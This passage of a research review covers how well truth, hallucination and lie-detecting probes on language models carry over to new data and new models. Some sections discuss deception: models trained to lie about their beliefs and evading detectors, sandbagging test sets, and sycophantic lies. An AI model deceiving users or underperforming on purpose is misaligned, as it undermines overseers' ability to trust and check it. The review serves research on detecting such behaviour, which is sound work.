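If probes fail because they learn the quirks of one dataset, training on many datasets should help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama-2-7B in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. A logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on new questions from that dataset but 54% accurate on eight other datasets. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63% accuracy on those eight.

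They then trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight datasets, which cover three other kinds of task: short factual questions, summarisation and sentence completion. Average accuracy rose to 69% for logistic regression and 70% for the difference of means. Adding training data from the test datasets raised logistic regression to 79%. Training on more varied tasks therefore closed about three-fifths of the gap between 54% and 79% without using examples of the test tasks.

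The number of examples mattered much less than the number of datasets. Ten examples from each dataset, or 410 in total, gave about the same accuracy as up to 800 from each. Someone with a fixed labelling budget would probably do better to label a few examples from many sources than thousands from one. Liu and colleagues also found that probes reading the outputs of selected attention heads scored at least three points higher than probes reading ordinary layer activations, so a small part of the improvement may come from the design of the probe.

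Which of the two linear probes to choose depends on how unfamiliar the test data is. Logistic regression gained ten points when its training included the test datasets, while the difference of means gained only about one. On summaries from XSum, a news dataset, logistic regression rose from 64% to 90%. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for most datasets that didn't come with wrong options, so some of that increase could come from the probe learning how GPT-4's false summaries differ from real ones.

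Liu and colleagues measured the 70% accuracy mostly on prewritten answers, so a probe in a real system would also have to carry over to the model's own errors. An accuracy of 70% on balanced data is also still low. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same datasets reached 78%, but this requires changing the model or running a second one.

### Choosing which directions to use

Another approach keeps the training data but restricts which parts of the activations a probe can use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play scenarios in which the model was honest or deceptive. They tested the probes on reports that conceal insider trading and on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

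The researchers first found the 100 directions along which the training activations vary most. For each direction, a language model read the eight examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described how the two groups differed, and rated how likely that difference was to apply in other settings. The researchers then trained a new probe on only the 19 directions that twice received the highest rating the model gave.

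| Test | All activations | 19 chosen directions | Directions chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading reports | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Sandbagging | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

The last column is close to an upper limit for this approach because the researchers used labelled examples from the test domain to choose the directions, though they still fitted the probe's weights on role-play data. Useful directions therefore existed for both insider trading and sandbagging. Choosing directions by the language model's ratings gave most of the benefit for insider trading but only a quarter of it for sandbagging. Choosing the 19 directions with the greatest variance did much worse than using the ratings.

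A probe's weights were also a poor guide to which directions would transfer. When Yoo and Skapars kept only the directions the role-play probe relied on most, transfer was no better than with all the activations. This fits the finding that narrow training data contain clues specific to those data, which work at least as well as general ones until the data change.

These results come from one model and one training dataset, and they concern deception rather than factual mistakes. A description such as "concealing information from a manager" may be easy to recognise as relevant to other kinds of deception. It is less clear which descriptions a language model should look for when choosing directions to detect a wrong date.

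### Why do the results disagree?

The table compares the main results. Figures are AUROC, except for percentages, which are accuracy.

| Change from training to test | Source | Model | Familiar data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative to negated statements, early layers | Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Lists of two cities to lists of five | Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Near 1 | 0.57 |
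| Definitions to empirical facts | *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | Llama-3.3-70B | Above 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary truth to sycophantic lying | *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | Llama-3.3-70B | Above 0.95 | About 0.55 |
| Factual answers to medical answers | Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Factual answers to mathematics | Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.87 | 0.86 |
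| RAGTruth to SQuAD | *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors* | Llama-2-7B | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Two question datasets to a third | *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* | Gemma 3 12B | Not reported | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA to eight other datasets | Liu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 82% | 54% |
| 41 datasets to new tasks | Liu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 79%, with the test datasets in training | 69% |

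Model size explains little of the disagreement. Obeso and colleagues' probe for an 8B model transferred to medical prompts almost as well as their probe for a 70B model, while the probes for Gemma 3 12B barely beat guessing on new datasets. In Liu and colleagues' tests on new tasks, the difference of means scored 70% with Llama-2-7B and 74% with Llama-2-13B, but 77% with Mistral-7B. Size may matter more for negation and comparisons, where Marks and Tegmark found clear differences between models of different sizes in the same family.

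The variety of the training data has stronger support as an explanation, because Liu and colleagues varied it while using the same model and test datasets. It also fits several other rows. Obeso and colleagues trained on answers about a wide range of subjects, whereas the probes that failed on SQuAD were trained on three tasks and the Gemma probes on two datasets. But variety can't help if the activations hold little information, as seems to happen when a small model has to count five cities.

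Probes also handle a new subject better than a new task. In the medical test, the model still wrote long factual answers, and the probe still scored names and dates. From RAGTruth to SQuAD, the source texts, prompts and labelling method all changed. The main exception is mathematics, where Obeso and colleagues' probe did well on a task missing from its training data.

The contrast with the Gemma probe, which scored 0.57 on school mathematics, may be due to which tokens each probe uses. The Gemma probe used a single fixed position, which follows a name in trivia and a final number in mathematics. Obeso and colleagues scored every token and took the maximum, so their probe could respond to a mistake in the middle of a solution and depended less on how the answer ended. Applying both methods to the same solutions, and comparing them with length alone, would show whether the choice of tokens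 explains the difference.

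## What does a probe detect: truth, familiarity or a quirk of the data?

A probe with a high AUROC may be detecting whether a statement is true, whether the model readily recalls something about the subject, or a quirk of the dataset, such as wrong answers being longer. These features are correlated in most training data, so researchers can tell them apart only by testing the probe on data where they are not.

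### Do truth directions affect the model's answers?

If a model stores truth along some direction and uses it, moving a false statement's activations along that direction should make the model treat the statement as true. Marks and Tegmark tested this with statements about Spanish words. Their prompt gave two labelled examples, then a new statement followed by "This statement is:". They added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of the new statement.

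Let d be the probability of the reply "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", averaged over many statements. The effect of the intervention is

effect = (d_shifted − d_false) / (d_true − d_false)

where d_false and d_true are the averages for false and true statements without any intervention, and d_shifted is the average for false statements with it. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed. An effect of 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does genuinely true ones. For example, if d is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, an intervention that raises the false statements to 0.59 has an effect of 1.19/1.4 = 0.85. The reverse experiment subtracts the direction from true statements.

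| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
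| "Likely" passages | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| "Likely" passages | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities can almost reverse LLaMA-2-13B's true/false classifications of statements about Spanish vocabulary. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the direction than accuracy on a new topic is, because a probe can be accurate by relying on information that the model doesn't use.

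The difference of means usually had a larger effect than logistic regression, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. This may be partly because the difference of means moved the activations further. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would raise the probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one. The activations then move by the distance between the two class means, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the probe's direction and the difference of means. The difference of means therefore moves them the full distance, while a logistic regression probe at 70 degrees to it would move them only about a third as far.

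A more accurate probe can also have a weaker causal effect. Training on "smaller than" statements as well as "larger than" statements made probes more accurate on the Spanish set, but for the 13B model it cut the difference-of-means probe's causal effect from 0.71 to 0.26 in the false-to-true test. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and did not explain it.

### Truth or probable text?

A probe trained on the "likely" passages, which contain no factual claims, accurately classified statements about Spanish translations, because the true translations are also the probable ones. It did worse than guessing on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, such as negated statements. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations work on both kinds of data, so they must use something besides the probability of the text.

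The intervention results are less clear on this point. In the 13B model, the difference-of-means direction from the "likely" passages had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, which are large for a direction that has nothing to do with facts. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish statements (0.95), but they list the result as an open question.

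The choice of test statements therefore weakens the causal evidence. Repeating the interventions on the negated Spanish statements, where the correlation is −0.89, would be more informative. A truth direction should still turn false verdicts into true ones there, while a direction for probable text should not. Even if the interventions succeeded, the direction could represent common belief rather than truth, since the two agree on all these simple facts.

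### Recall and consistency

Cheang and colleagues argue in the 2026 *Findings of the ACL* that a model's internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall. If so, an error based on a familiar association would look like a correct answer in those states. For example, a model might name Sydney as the capital of Australia because the two names often occur together, and its activations might show the same signs of recall as they would for "Canberra".

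A probe that detects only recall can still get a respectable score. Consider 1,000 invented answers:

| | Recalled readily | Guessed |
|---|---|---|
| 700 correct answers | 600 | 100 |
| 300 wrong answers | 100 | 200 |

A probe that gives every guess the same high score and every recalled answer the same low score has an AUROC of 0.76, about what linear probes achieved on trivia answers from the Qwen3 models. But such a probe can't distinguish the 100 wrong answers in the first column from the 600 correct ones.

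*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudever, September 2026) found a similar pattern in models trained to predict their own accuracy. The study used ten open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model had to predict how much probability it would give to the correct option. Unlike ordinary probing, the training changed the models, because it adjusted LoRA adapters as well as a linear probe.

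The researchers compared these predictions with the model's actual accuracy and with its output consistency:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives to the options, and M is the number of options. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, its consistency is 0.88. If the favoured option is wrong, the model's accuracy on that question is 0.01.

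For Qwen3.5-9B, on medical topics kept out of training, the predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The predictions were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. Across the ten models, the correlation with consistency was on average 0.12 higher than the correlation with accuracy on the science and medical datasets. On arithmetic, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions instead correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues note that the arithmetic test topics were much closer to the training topics.

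They also found that the models learned to track consistency early in training and that this carried over to other datasets. The models learned to track accuracy later, and this worked only on questions similar to the training data. This may explain why probes keep only some of their AUROC on new data. But the models had to predict before answering, so they had no answer to check. A probe on a finished answer might detect errors that these predictions could not.

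Obeso and colleagues' trivia results seem to count against the idea that probes detect only consistency. For Llama-3.3-70B, their linear probe clearly beat semantic entropy, which measures consistency directly. However, they removed questions with mixed results, so a probe could score well by recognising which questions are hard, without detecting anything about the answer itself.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) conjecture that models may lack the information needed to separate all their errors from their correct answers. Their evidence includes confidently wrong answers and the poor transfer of truth probes. The poor transfer is weak evidence, because a probe can miss a useful signal that is present. For example, Yoo and Skapars found directions that transferred well to new kinds of deception, although ordinary training had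 not favoured them.

If the conjecture is right, blocking errors will still mean losing many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has a confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more. They propose that models express their uncertainty instead. This requires a model to detect when it might answer differently, but not when a confident answer is wrong, so a probe that detects only consistency would be enough.

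### Clues from the task and the length of the answer

A detector can also score well without any information about truth or recall. *RAGTruth* mixes three tasks, and Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* tested a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. The rule's AUROC was 0.71, about the same as those of Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA network (0.70) and a probe trained to predict semantic entropy (0.71) on the same data.

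The best published detector in the comparison, ReDeEP, barely beat the rule, scoring 0.73 or 0.75 depending on the version. ReDeEP combines the model's attention to the source text with a measure of how much its feed-forward blocks change its predictions. Within single tasks, the 0.73 version scored 0.40 on business descriptions, 0.64 on questions and 0.58 on summaries. The overall score is higher than any of these because many of the pairs used to calculate it consist of a hallucinated business description and a faithful answer or summary, and a detector can get those right by recognising the task. The paper's linear probes, described earlier, did better within single tasks, so the activations contain some information beyond which task the text came from.

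Answer length can also inflate scores, even within one task. The 25-character rule described earlier for HaluEval has an AUROC of about 0.93, so length alone could account for most of the advantage that Aiersilan's probes had over guessing on that dataset. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors* points out that uncertainty measures also correlate with length, so comparing a probe with them doesn't solve the problem.

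### Labels that the answer alone can't predict

Bhandari and colleagues designed their labels, published in November 2026, to remove such clues. As described earlier, the probe predicts whether an appended "True" or "False" fits the model's answer:

| Model's answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | 1 (fits) |
| Correct | False | 0 (doesn't fit) |
| Wrong | True | 0 (doesn't fit) |
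| Wrong | False | 1 (fits) |

The four classes are equally common, so neither the answer nor the appended word predicts the label by itself.

The researchers trained small neural networks on TriviaQA with these labels and compared them with networks trained on ordinary right-or-wrong labels. For HaluEval, they gave the models only the questions and used the answers the models generated, so the length gap in HaluEval's own answers did not affect the results. Each cell gives the AUROC with the new labels, then with the ordinary ones.

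| Test data | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (in-distribution) | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.62 |
| HaluEval (out-of-distribution) | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.61 |
| PopQA (out-of-distribution) | 0.65 / 0.54 | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

Probes trained on the new labels did better in five of the six out-of-distribution comparisons, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.74. For Gemma and Llama, probes trained on the ordinary labels did better on TriviaQA and worse elsewhere, as we would expect if they had learned clues specific to TriviaQA. But Llama's gains were small, and Qwen doesn't fit the pattern because its ordinary probe was much worse even on TriviaQA, where such clues should have helped.

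The token position is another possible cause. The ordinary probes used the last token of the answer, while the new ones used the appended word, and that word may lead the model to assess the answer before the probe reads its activations. The two kinds of probe also used different layers. Bhandari and colleagues say they have not yet tested the labels at a fixed token. The scores also measure different things, since one is for judging whether a word fits and the other is for judging whether an answer is right.

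Even a clearly better result would not show that the probe detects truth. A network can combine answer length with the appended word, and it could combine familiarity with that word in the same way. The language model might also represent "True" as fitting whenever an answer is familiar, and then even a linear probe could detect familiarity.

### When is a signal a belief?

Levinstein and Herrmann argue in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (2023) that accuracy on labelled statements can't justify describing a truth probe as reading what the model believes, though researchers often describe it this way.

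They argue that researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, which excludes claims such as "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase". Among the remaining statements, truth coincides with many other properties. A probe could be detecting whether a statement is true and easy to verify online, true and commonly believed, or accepted by the scientific community. More varied data can rule out some of these possibilities, but ruling out all of them would require statements that nobody can label reliably. If some labels are wrong because the researchers share a common misconception, a probe for common belief will score higher than a probe for truth.

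Probes trained without labels can also detect something other than truth. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from Burns and colleagues, trains a probe to give a statement and its negation different scores that add up to 1, as their probabilities should. But many properties other than truth meet this condition. For example, the probability that a claim is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on LLaMA-30B, the probes met the condition well but were only 50% to 57% accurate.

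A probe's score also differs from the model's confidence. Training penalises the probe for inaccurate probabilities, but it doesn't penalise the language model. A score of 0.73 may therefore mean only that the probe can't separate the classes well at that layer, even if the model clearly classifies the statement as true or false a few layers later.

Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. They disagree with critics who argue that a system built to predict the next token can't be sensitive to truth. Tracking truth may help a model predict text, just as an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies. Whether models do track truth is a question for experiments. Their argument suggests that a signal should count as a belief only if it behaves consistently when researchers negate or combine statements and the model uses it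 to produce its output.

Logic also prevents any probe from being right about every English sentence. Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, considers a sentence stating that the probe will score that very sentence as false. The sentence is true if the probe scores it as false and false if the probe scores it as true, so the probe is wrong either way. This matters little for hallucination detection, because statements containing a wrong date or an invented court case are not about the probe.

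### Probe readings that follow a persona

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, November 2026) tested whether models use the signal that truth probes read. Ghosh asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then accepted between 41% and 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The probe readings for these claims also moved towards "true".

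Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the activations. If the persona changed the answers through the signal along those directions, this should have restored the usual answers, but it reduced the persona's effect by at most 13%, and in some cases not at all. A probe at the position where the model produces its answer had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with that answer, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. A probe can therefore predict an answer well from a signal that contributes little to it.

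Ghosh's result is compatible with the large effects that Marks and Tegmark found. They showed that adding a direction can alter a model's verdict, while Ghosh showed that the model can still reach its answer after directions are removed. A model with several copies of the same information could produce both results. Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect, and tested only linear probes.

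A persona prompt might also raise the scores of false statements in general, whatever the character would believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* controls for this by comparing two kinds of claim on the same topic, both false by today's standards, only one of which the historical character would have accepted. A difference between their scores must come from something other than present-day truth, most plausibly the character's views.

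In practice, a prompt could change a hallucination detector's score for a claim that is still false. For example, if a user asks for an answer in the voice of a medieval physician, the model may make false medical claims that the probe classifies as true.

### Lie detectors on models trained to lie

A lie detector has to detect more than whether a statement is true, because lying depends on what the speaker believes. In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study of how well such detectors work. The study first examined seven existing families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive. For most of the families, it found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned the reply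 by rote.

They therefore trained 13 models of their own, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning stated the belief that its reply denied. One model, for example, assumes that every user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but when a user asks, it denies having information about the user's gender.

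The table compares three detectors on these models and on models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies accepted, so guessing gives 0.5. All figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
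| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe on the reply had a balanced accuracy close to chance on trained lies, but its AUROC was 0.75. Much of its failure therefore came from the threshold, which the researchers had set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. A better threshold would recover only some of the loss, because the AUROC also fell.

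To test whether training had caused the detectors' low scores, Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead to produce the gender behaviour. The "did you lie?" probe then had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training had lowered its score on the trained models. The other two detectors did badly even on the prompted version, so they had probably never learned a signal that covers this kind of lie.

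A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained models. The comparison favours this reader because the researchers had chosen examples whose reasoning revealed what the tested model believed. This problem is hard to avoid, because researchers need evidence of a model's beliefs to label its statement as a lie. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can already expose.

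Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how the code released with *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* set its threshold. After they corrected it, recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from at least 96% to 73%. The AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 mentioned earlier don't depend on a threshold, so this error would not affect them.

These results concern deliberate lies, and honest mistakes may leave different traces. But if a probe reliably detected a model's beliefs, training the model to deny one of them should not have changed the probe's output so much.

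### Which control tests should a study run?

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors* recommends comparing every detector with simple rules based on features of the dataset and with a plain linear probe. It also recommends testing on a dataset that played no part in training or tuning, checking that the detector handles negation and other logical operations, and checking whether it can locate the error within an answer. The experiments above suggest more specific controls for each rival explanation:

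| Rival explanation | Control test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Length or task | Score the test set by that feature alone, then test the probe on items that share it | The probe still separates right from wrong |
| Hard questions | Compare right and wrong answers to the same question | The wrong answers score higher |
| Probable text | Test on negated statements, alongside a probe trained on "likely" passages | Only the truth probe works |
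| Familiarity | Test true and false statements about well-known and obscure subjects separately | The probe works on both groups |
| Persona | Compare matched falsehoods that the character would and wouldn't accept | Both get the same score |

To test whether a model uses a probe's direction, researchers should try both adding it to the model's activations and removing it, and compare the effects with those of a random direction of the same length. A large change to the activations might alter the model's verdict merely by disrupting its computation, and without the comparison researchers could mistake this for an effect of the probe's direction.

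Errors that a model makes consistently need a separate test, because the recall and consistency accounts both predict that a probe will miss them. A researcher could ask each question ten times, keep only the questions that get the same answer every time, and test whether the probe separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, and a probe that does better must be using something else. The right and wrong answers should concern equally well-known subjects, so that the probe can't separate them by how obscure the subject is. The test also needs many errors, because even with 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, a probe that performs at chance will usually have an AUROC anywhere from 0.42 to 0.58.

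## Does a probe still work when the model changes?

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, and developers often replace their models. Researchers use "transfer between models" to mean any of three ways to keep a detector after such a change. They can apply the old weights directly to a successor trained from the old model, which works only if the further training has left the activations much as they were. They can convert the weights to fit an unrelated model, which requires the two models to arrange the same information in a similar way. Or they can leave the detector on the old model and have that model process the new one's text. The two models' activations then don't need to be similar, but the old model's activations must reflect errors that the new model made.

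### Using the same weights on a successor

Developers make most chat models by training a base model to predict text, then training it further to follow instructions. Others come from distillation, which here means fine-tuning a model on text from a stronger model. Neither process changes the number of layers or the length of the vectors, so a probe for the base model can run unchanged on the resulting model.

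*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested whether probes trained on a base model still work on later versions of it. The probes detect harmful requests, not hallucinations. The study used four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each of which has a chat version from its developer and a reasoning version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Tsatsos trained a logistic regression probe on each base model and applied it unchanged to both later versions, then trained new probes on those versions for comparison. The training data came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless and harmful requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in requests about killing a Python process and killing a person. The table gives AUROCs on kinds of prompt left out of training.

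| Base model | Base model, own probe | Distilled, old probe | Distilled, new probe | Chat, old probe | Chat, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

Moving the old probe to a successor changed its AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027. This understates the loss from reusing the probe, because a probe can separate the two kinds of prompt more easily in the successors than in the base models. The old probe's AUROC was between 0.006 and 0.033 lower than that of a new probe for the same successor, which is still a small loss.

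The activations changed considerably. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees. To see why this affects the old probe so little, suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds in activation space, with the same spread in every direction. Turning a probe by an angle θ away from the line between their centres multiplies the gap between the two groups' average scores by cos θ, but leaves the spread of the scores unchanged. At 30 degrees, cos θ is 0.87, so if a new probe would have an AUROC of 0.92, the old one would have 0.89. At 60 degrees the old probe's AUROC would be 0.76, and at 90 degrees it would be 0.5.

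On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Like the ordinary cosines discussed earlier, the angles were a poor guide to performance, probably because part of the turn was towards directions along which activations barely vary. Tsatsos also built directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". These turned by similar amounts, so the turn seems to be a general effect of distillation.

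The threshold transferred less well than the ranking. On prompts from the OR-Bench dataset that sound dangerous but are harmless, the probes raised false alarms 29% to 42% of the time in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. Anyone who reuses a probe should therefore check its threshold, even if its AUROC has barely changed.

Changing a model's numerical precision may harm a probe's performance more than distilling the model does. The precision mismatch mentioned earlier lowered the AUROC of the probes in *Grounding Probes* by between 0.02 and 0.16. A developer who compresses a model to make it cheaper to run should therefore test the probe again, even though the model's training has not changed.

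### Would a hallucination probe survive as well?

Harmfulness is a property of the prompt, so Tsatsos could use the same labelled prompts for every model. The test is harder for a hallucination probe because a successor model writes different answers and makes different mistakes. The probe may also be detecting how familiar a subject is to the model, which further training can change.

Chat training can also rearrange the directions related to truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that probes for ordinary truth detect sycophantic lies less well in chat models than in base models. Each model had its own probes, so the study didn't test whether a probe trained on one model works on another. But the result suggests that after an update, a probe might stay accurate on plain facts and become less accurate on another kind of falsehood.

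More direct evidence about hallucination comes from attention heads, the units within an attention block that each gather information from earlier tokens. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a small probe on each head's output at the end of an answer to distinguish answers that fit the supplied text or image from hallucinated ones. They call the probe's accuracy the head's Truth Score. The scores in a base language model correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98 with those in versions of the model that can also process images.

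When the researchers used different datasets for the two models, the correlation was still 0.51 to 0.64 within the Vicuna family. It was only 0.04 to 0.08 between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning had changed the attention weights very little, which probably explains why the same heads remained useful. The average difference in weights was about 0.03 within the family and 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

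This doesn't establish that an old probe would work on the descendant. Choi and colleagues trained new probes for every model, and a head can stay informative while the direction that separates true from false answers changes. A researcher can still reuse the list of heads worth probing. Strengthening the high-scoring heads also reduced hallucinations in the descendants, and the base model's scores worked about as well for this as the descendants' own.

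### Rotating a probe to fit an unrelated model

Two models trained from scratch may have vectors of different lengths. Even if the lengths match, the 100th entry in one has no particular relation to the 100th in the other. A probe trained on one model therefore won't work when applied directly to the other. *CHORD* trained three existing kinds of probe, including the difference of means and Azaria and Mitchell's network, on two model families and tested them on a third. Their average AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.52.

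The distances between vectors may still be similar in the two models. If sentences about cooking lie close together in one model and far from sentences about law, the same is probably true in the other. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, use this to convert a probe without any labels from the new model:

1. They run 600 ordinary sentences through both models and save one vector per sentence from each, at the last token and 60% of the way through the layers.
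2. They subtract each model's average vector, so that both sets are centred on zero.
3. They find the rotation that brings the old model's vectors as close as possible to the new model's. It can turn or reflect the whole set but can't stretch it.
4. They apply the same rotation to the probe's weights and use the result on the new model.

Let a_i and b_i be the centred vectors for sentence i in the old and new models. If the vectors have the same length, the rotation R minimises

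sum over i of |R·a_i − b_i|², subject to RᵀR = I

where I is the identity matrix. The solution comes from a standard matrix decomposition. A computer adds up the products b_i·a_iᵀ, factors the resulting matrix as USVᵀ, and sets R = UVᵀ. A similar calculation handles models whose vectors differ in length.

For example, suppose one sentence has the vector (1, 0) in the old model and (0, 1) in the new one, and a second sentence has (0, 1) in the old model and (−1, 0) in the new one. A quarter turn maps the old vectors exactly onto the new ones. The same turn changes probe weights of (2, 1) into (−1, 2), so the first sentence scores 2 in both models and the second scores 1 in both. The vectors of real models match only approximately, and 600 sentences can't cover every direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

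Alpman and Altun tested six models from four families, giving 30 ordered pairs. On TruthfulQA, a converted difference-of-means probe had a typical AUROC of 0.82. Its above-chance performance was 74% that of a logistic probe trained on the new model and 86% that of a difference-of-means probe trained on the new model. The converted probe is useful, but a probe trained on only 21 labelled TruthfulQA examples from the new model did as well. Conversion is therefore most useful when even a few dozen labels are unavailable.

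### Which probes convert best?

The probe that is most accurate on its own model is not the best one to convert. Alpman and Altun varied the amount of shrinkage in an LDA probe, from almost full correction for covariance to none, which gives the difference of means. These are the AUROCs on TruthfulQA in their first 12 model pairs:

| Probe | Trained on the new model | Converted from another model |
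|---|---|---|
| Nearly full covariance correction | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Slight correction | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Difference of means | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The correction relies more on directions in which activations vary little, and those directions match poorly between models.

More flexible maps did worse too. Ridge regression and neural networks can stretch the space as well as rotate it, so they matched the 600 sentences more closely than a rotation did. But across four tasks, probes converted with them had a typical AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the rotation. When fitted to ordinary sentences, these maps shrink directions that matter little for such text, and a truth probe may depend on some of those directions. Using more relevant sentences helped. Fitting the rotation to unlabelled examples from TruthfulQA itself raised the probe's AUROC to 0.86.

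Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by the angles between its activations and those of a few hundred fixed examples, instead of fitting a map. This gives a list of the same length for every model, so a probe trained on one model's lists can run on another's. Their probes predict which of two options is correct before the model answers. When the probes moved between models, AUROC stayed at 0.96 on MMLU but fell from 0.89 to 0.73 on TruthfulQA. Alpman and Altun ran this method on their own four tasks and found that the rotation did better, by 0.11 for logistic probes. However, Bakker and Louizos report that their probes keep working better after model updates than ordinary ones do.

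### When the label depends on the model

The TruthfulQA labels are the same for every model, because an answer's truth doesn't depend on which model processes it. Alpman and Altun also tested probes for whether a model will change its answer to agree with a biased user, which does depend on the model. Converted logistic probes scored only 0.62, compared with 0.82 for probes trained on the new model. The gap was smaller for difference-of-means probes, which scored 0.71 when converted and 0.78 when trained on the new model.

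Part of the problem is that the models give in to the user on different prompts. On one subset, where the user's view contradicted the right answer, nearly all of the difference-of-means probe's loss came from disagreement between the models' labels. On the full set, this disagreement explained 31% of the loss, and the rest came from the converted direction fitting the new model badly.

Hallucination labels depend partly on the model. Whether a model will answer a question wrongly depends on what it has learned, so a probe that runs before the answer has much the same problem as the sycophancy probe. Once the answer exists, the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia is false whichever model wrote it. But the signal in the activations may still depend on the model, for example if the subject was common in one model's training data and absent from the other's. The 0.82 on TruthfulQA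 comes from prepared answers, so it doesn't show whether the signal differs between models.

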